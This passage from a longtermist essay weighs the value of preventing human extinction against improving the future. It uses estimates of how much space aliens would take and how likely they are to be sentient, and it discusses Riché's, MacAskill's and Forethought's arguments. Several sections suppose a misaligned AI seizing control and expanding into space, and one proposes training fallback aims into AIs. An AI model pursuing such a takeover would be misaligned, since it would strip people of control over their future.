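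Extinction would kill everyone alive now and a takeover might not, so counting their interests gives extinction more weight than the threshold does. Michael St Jules, another participant, holds a person-affecting view, on which making people happy matters but creating happy people has no benefit. MacAskill pointed out that almost anything we do changes which people are born later, so we can hardly make particular future people better off. But our actions don't change which distant aliens will exist, so we could benefit particular aliens by leaving resources for them. If nothing can be good for a being that feels nothing, we could benefit only sentient aliens this way, so p matters on a person-affecting view too.

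### Riché's advice

Riché gauges how far his Existence Neutrality Hypothesis holds by dividing the expected value without human expansion by the expected value with it. He estimates that aliens would take 84% of the space humans would otherwise occupy, and guesses that they would do about 90% as well with it as humans would. Multiplying the two gives a ratio of roughly 75%, so human expansion would add only a quarter of the value it appears to create.

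He therefore advises people to put less weight on bare survival and more on the quality of whatever civilisation Earth produces. As a fallback, which he calls "Plan B", he recommends making a misaligned AI less likely to expand into space.

He compares these kinds of work with a simple model in which a misaligned AI produces nothing of value. In its optimistic case, humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, and a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of never expanding. He also assumes that a probability is harder to change when it is close to 0 or 1. The table gives the value of each kind of work as a percentage of the best option. The middle column is a new calculation with his model. It assumes that all human resources but only 35% of alien resources go to minds that feel.

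| Kind of work | Aliens recover nothing | Aliens recover 26% | Aliens recover 75% (Riché) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a civilisation from Earth more likely to be aligned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Splitting effort equally between alignment and survival | 78% | 71% | 57% |
| Preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics | 56% | 41% | 14% |
| Keeping a misaligned AI from expanding | 0% | 20% | 56% |

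Riché's advice to put quality first holds in every column, but the fallback ranks above preventing pandemics only when p is above about 0.57. If human successors are no more likely to be sentient than aliens, his 75% figure and his ranking both apply again.

One version of the fallback is to train AIs from the start towards aims we would want them to have if alignment failed, such as indifference to space. If alignment succeeded, people could change those aims later. The plan works only if developers who fail to give an AI good values can still give it a simpler aim that lasts. The plan could also do harm. If the AI would produce a value of 0.2 per star, keeping it on Earth is an improvement only when p is above 0.29, the same threshold as before.

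Riché also speculates that some AI safety work could be harmful if it mainly saves a civilisation that will later fail at alignment. With r at 0.7, saving a civilisation from extinction is worthwhile as long as its chance of later falling to a worthless, expanding AI is below 1 − 0.7p. Doubts about alien sentience make this worry much weaker, because they raise that limit from 30% if all alien resources go to minds that feel to about 75% if p is 0.35.

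### Can we steer only our own future?

MacAskill told Riché that similar reasoning had already led him to favour improving the future over preventing total extinction. He thought this reasoning would reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. Riché agreed, but said his view would change if we learned that the universe is more crowded than he thinks or that another intelligent species would soon evolve on Earth.

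Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, found it implausible that humans and aliens would produce similar value. He said he has some control over what humans do but none over what aliens do, and that the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché answered that his claim is about the average value each civilisation produces, not how much anyone can change it.

Riché is right that being able to steer a civilisation doesn't make it better than average, since aliens can steer theirs too. But John's point supports Riché's practical advice. If aliens will fill most of space anyway, we can improve only the part humans settle, and a one per cent improvement there is worth the same whatever aliens do elsewhere.

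MacAskill raised a harder problem. If people can change the value of Earth's future, it is arbitrary to assume that aliens will match its expected value before the change rather than after it. He thought we should compare our prospects with those of a randomly chosen civilisation. Riché replied that the problem is small as long as our actions change the expected value by less than about 1%.

That reply weakens the case for working on quality. If everything we can do to improve the future changes its value by less than 1%, then on Riché's own figures, removing four percentage points of extinction risk is worth at least as much. He might say that aligning AI has a much larger effect, as his model assumes. But then successful alignment would make humanity better than the average civilisation, and aliens would be a worse replacement for it.

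A commenter on *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* objected to relying on aliens at all, because no civilisation can be sure that it isn't the first to build superintelligent AI. If each one relaxes because it expects others to fill space, the one that is first may release a misaligned AI that takes everything. The commenter suggested that every civilisation should act as if it were first. The post's author thought this was a good point but wasn't sure everyone should act this way, because civilisations that all try to claim space may end up in conflict.

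### Improving the future instead of only securing it

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, reaches similar advice without relying on aliens. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment this century, and futures in which it does are 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making those futures as good as possible instead would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

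Aliens widen the gap if the failures are extinctions. This assumes that sentient aliens would do as well per star as humans would by default. With r at 0.7 and p at 0.35, the gain from removing the risk falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the ratio rises from 36 to 48. If p is 1, the ratio is 120. If the failures are all takeovers by a worthless AI that keeps aliens out, the ratio stays at 36.

Nobody can solve either problem completely, and MacAskill calls doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that the two kinds of work are of broadly similar priority. In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried that the effects of trying to improve values would fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill replied that AI could soon make some institutions permanent, and that whoever settles a star system may be able to defend it indefinitely.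 He thought such a lock-in was more likely this century than extinction, while Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction is at least as likely.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, where MacAskill works, argues against Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In one example, a world government would cut extinction risk from 1% to zero but make every later period 5% worse through authoritarian control. Under Bostrom's rule, this government would be the better choice because it removes the risk, even though expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.95.

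The essay measures futures by the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, so its method can take account of aliens. If m = 0.2, r = 0.7 and p = 1, human expansion makes a difference of +0.3 per star, extinction 0 and AI takeover −0.5. Takeover is then 0.5 below extinction, while human success is only 0.3 above it, so a rule that treats extinction and takeover as equally bad could lead to serious mistakes. If p = 0.35, the figures are about +0.76, 0 and −0.05, and treating extinction and takeover as equally bad does little harm.

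Much of the same work helps both to prevent extinction and to improve the future if we survive. For example, a more careful transition to superintelligent AI would do both. When someone in Tremlett's symposium asked what would change if improving the future mattered more, another participant found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. The participant thought that work on controlling dangerous AIs looks better if the priority is preventing extinction, while work on the sentience and rights of digital minds looks better if the priority is improving the future.

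### Two ways to be wrong about aliens

People could mistakenly treat sentient aliens as unfeeling, or mistakenly leave space to unfeeling aliens because they think somebody there will enjoy it. Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. For example, if people let a misaligned AI expand because they wrongly think aliens feel nothing, the region produces a value of 0.2 per star instead of an expected 0.7. If they stop the AI for the sake of aliens who turn out to feel nothing, they lose the 0.2 per star.

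The possible losses are different when humans decide whether to settle an empty star that aliens would otherwise take. If sentient aliens would do exactly as well as humans, settling the star before they do loses nothing on the total view, but leaving it to unfeeling aliens loses 1. This assumes that the aliens who would have lived there are never born. Aliens who already live around a star could lose their homes or their lives, and a war could hurt both sides. A tentative belief that aliens feel nothing might therefore be enough reason to settle an empty star, but not to drive aliens from a star where they already live.

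We are also poor judges of whether aliens are sentient, because we gain if they feel nothing. If two sentient civilisations were each sure of their own experience but gave the other a 35% chance of having any, each would conclude that a disputed star is worth nearly three times as much in its own hands, and both would be wrong. Before relying on such a conclusion, we should ask whether aliens with similar evidence about us would conclude that we feel nothing.

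Asking an AI may not remove the bias. *What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early tests in which language models kept giving human-centred answers, and written principles did not easily change this. People can also attribute sentience too readily, as Soares's example of empathy for stick figures shows, so raising p to correct for self-interest could make the estimate worse.

### What waiting would cost

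The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* implies that delaying expansion by a thousand years would lose about a millionth of the region's value if its resources last a billion years. Aliens are unlikely to take much in that time, since even Hanson and his co-authors expect that we won't meet them for hundreds of millions of years. The delay would be worthwhile if it gave people even a small chance of learning which minds can feel before they filled galaxies with minds that can't.

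Danger on Earth could make waiting far more harmful. If humanity faced a 0.01% risk of extinction each year while it waited, the risk over a thousand years would be about 9.5%. At p = 0.35, that risk would reduce what humans could achieve by about 7%. People should therefore delay the steps they can't undo while continuing to reduce the risks they already face.

Launching self-copying probes at close to the speed of light would be irreversible, because nobody could catch them. Replacing people with machines that might not feel would also be irreversible. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on acquiring or settling resources in space, treaties on space and digital minds that expire unless governments renew them, and international limits on AI development to give people more time to think. A ban on settlement would have to bind everyone, because a single company or country that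 broke it might claim most of what the others had left alone.

MacAskill hopes to reach "viatopia", a condition in which society can find its way to a very good future without having to choose one now. Existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish and people would make major decisions after careful thought. But more time helps only if those in power want to learn. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a permanent dictator might avoid learning what is good so that he doesn't have to change his aims.

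*The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* argues that we should study alien values now, since this seems no harder than modelling how aliens spread. A commenter replied that any AI advanced enough to meet aliens would predict their values better than we can. That is a good reason to put off deciding how to treat aliens when we meet them. But donors deciding between preventing pandemics and preventing AI takeover have to choose before such an AI exists.

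### Could humans trade with aliens that feel nothing?

If humans do expand and meet unfeeling aliens, they may not have to choose between taking the aliens' space and accepting that it will have no value. A commenter on Soares's essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* suggested a trade in which humans build their computers in the aliens' favourite shape and the aliens make their own computations joyful. Each side might have to give up very little.

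The gains from deals with aliens could be large because aliens may hold far more space than humans. In Finnveden's simulation, aliens have settled 95% of the reachable universe by the time our ships would arrive. If 65% of that space has no sentient minds, deals that made those regions a tenth as valuable as human-held space would add about 6% of the reachable universe's potential value, more than humans could add by settling the remaining 5%. Human survival might therefore be worth more if aliens aren't sentient, both because such aliens are poor replacements for us and because we could persuade them to create good experiences.

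Humans, or successors who care about experience, can trade with unfeeling aliens only if they survive and control something the aliens want and cannot take by force. The aliens would not agree to a request just because it was small relative to what they had. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* makes the same point about AI by observing that a man with $170 billion won't give you $77 just because he can afford it.

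The aliens must also be able to produce good experience without losing much efficiency. Schneider thinks consciousness may be inefficient. If it is, the aliens might have to slow down or redesign their computers to produce it. Humans would then have to offer something the aliens value enough to make that worthwhile.

Trade would require both sides to keep their promises even though messages between them would take millions of years to arrive. It also relies on assumptions about alien rationality, and *What can we say about the cosmic host* warns that these, like assumptions about the desire to expand, need better grounding. Aliens who learned how much humans care about experience might also find threats more profitable than trade.

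Humans would also have to know which computations feel good and be able to check that the aliens were running them. If humans were wrong about which ones feel good, they might give up resources for galaxies of machines that still felt nothing or were in pain.
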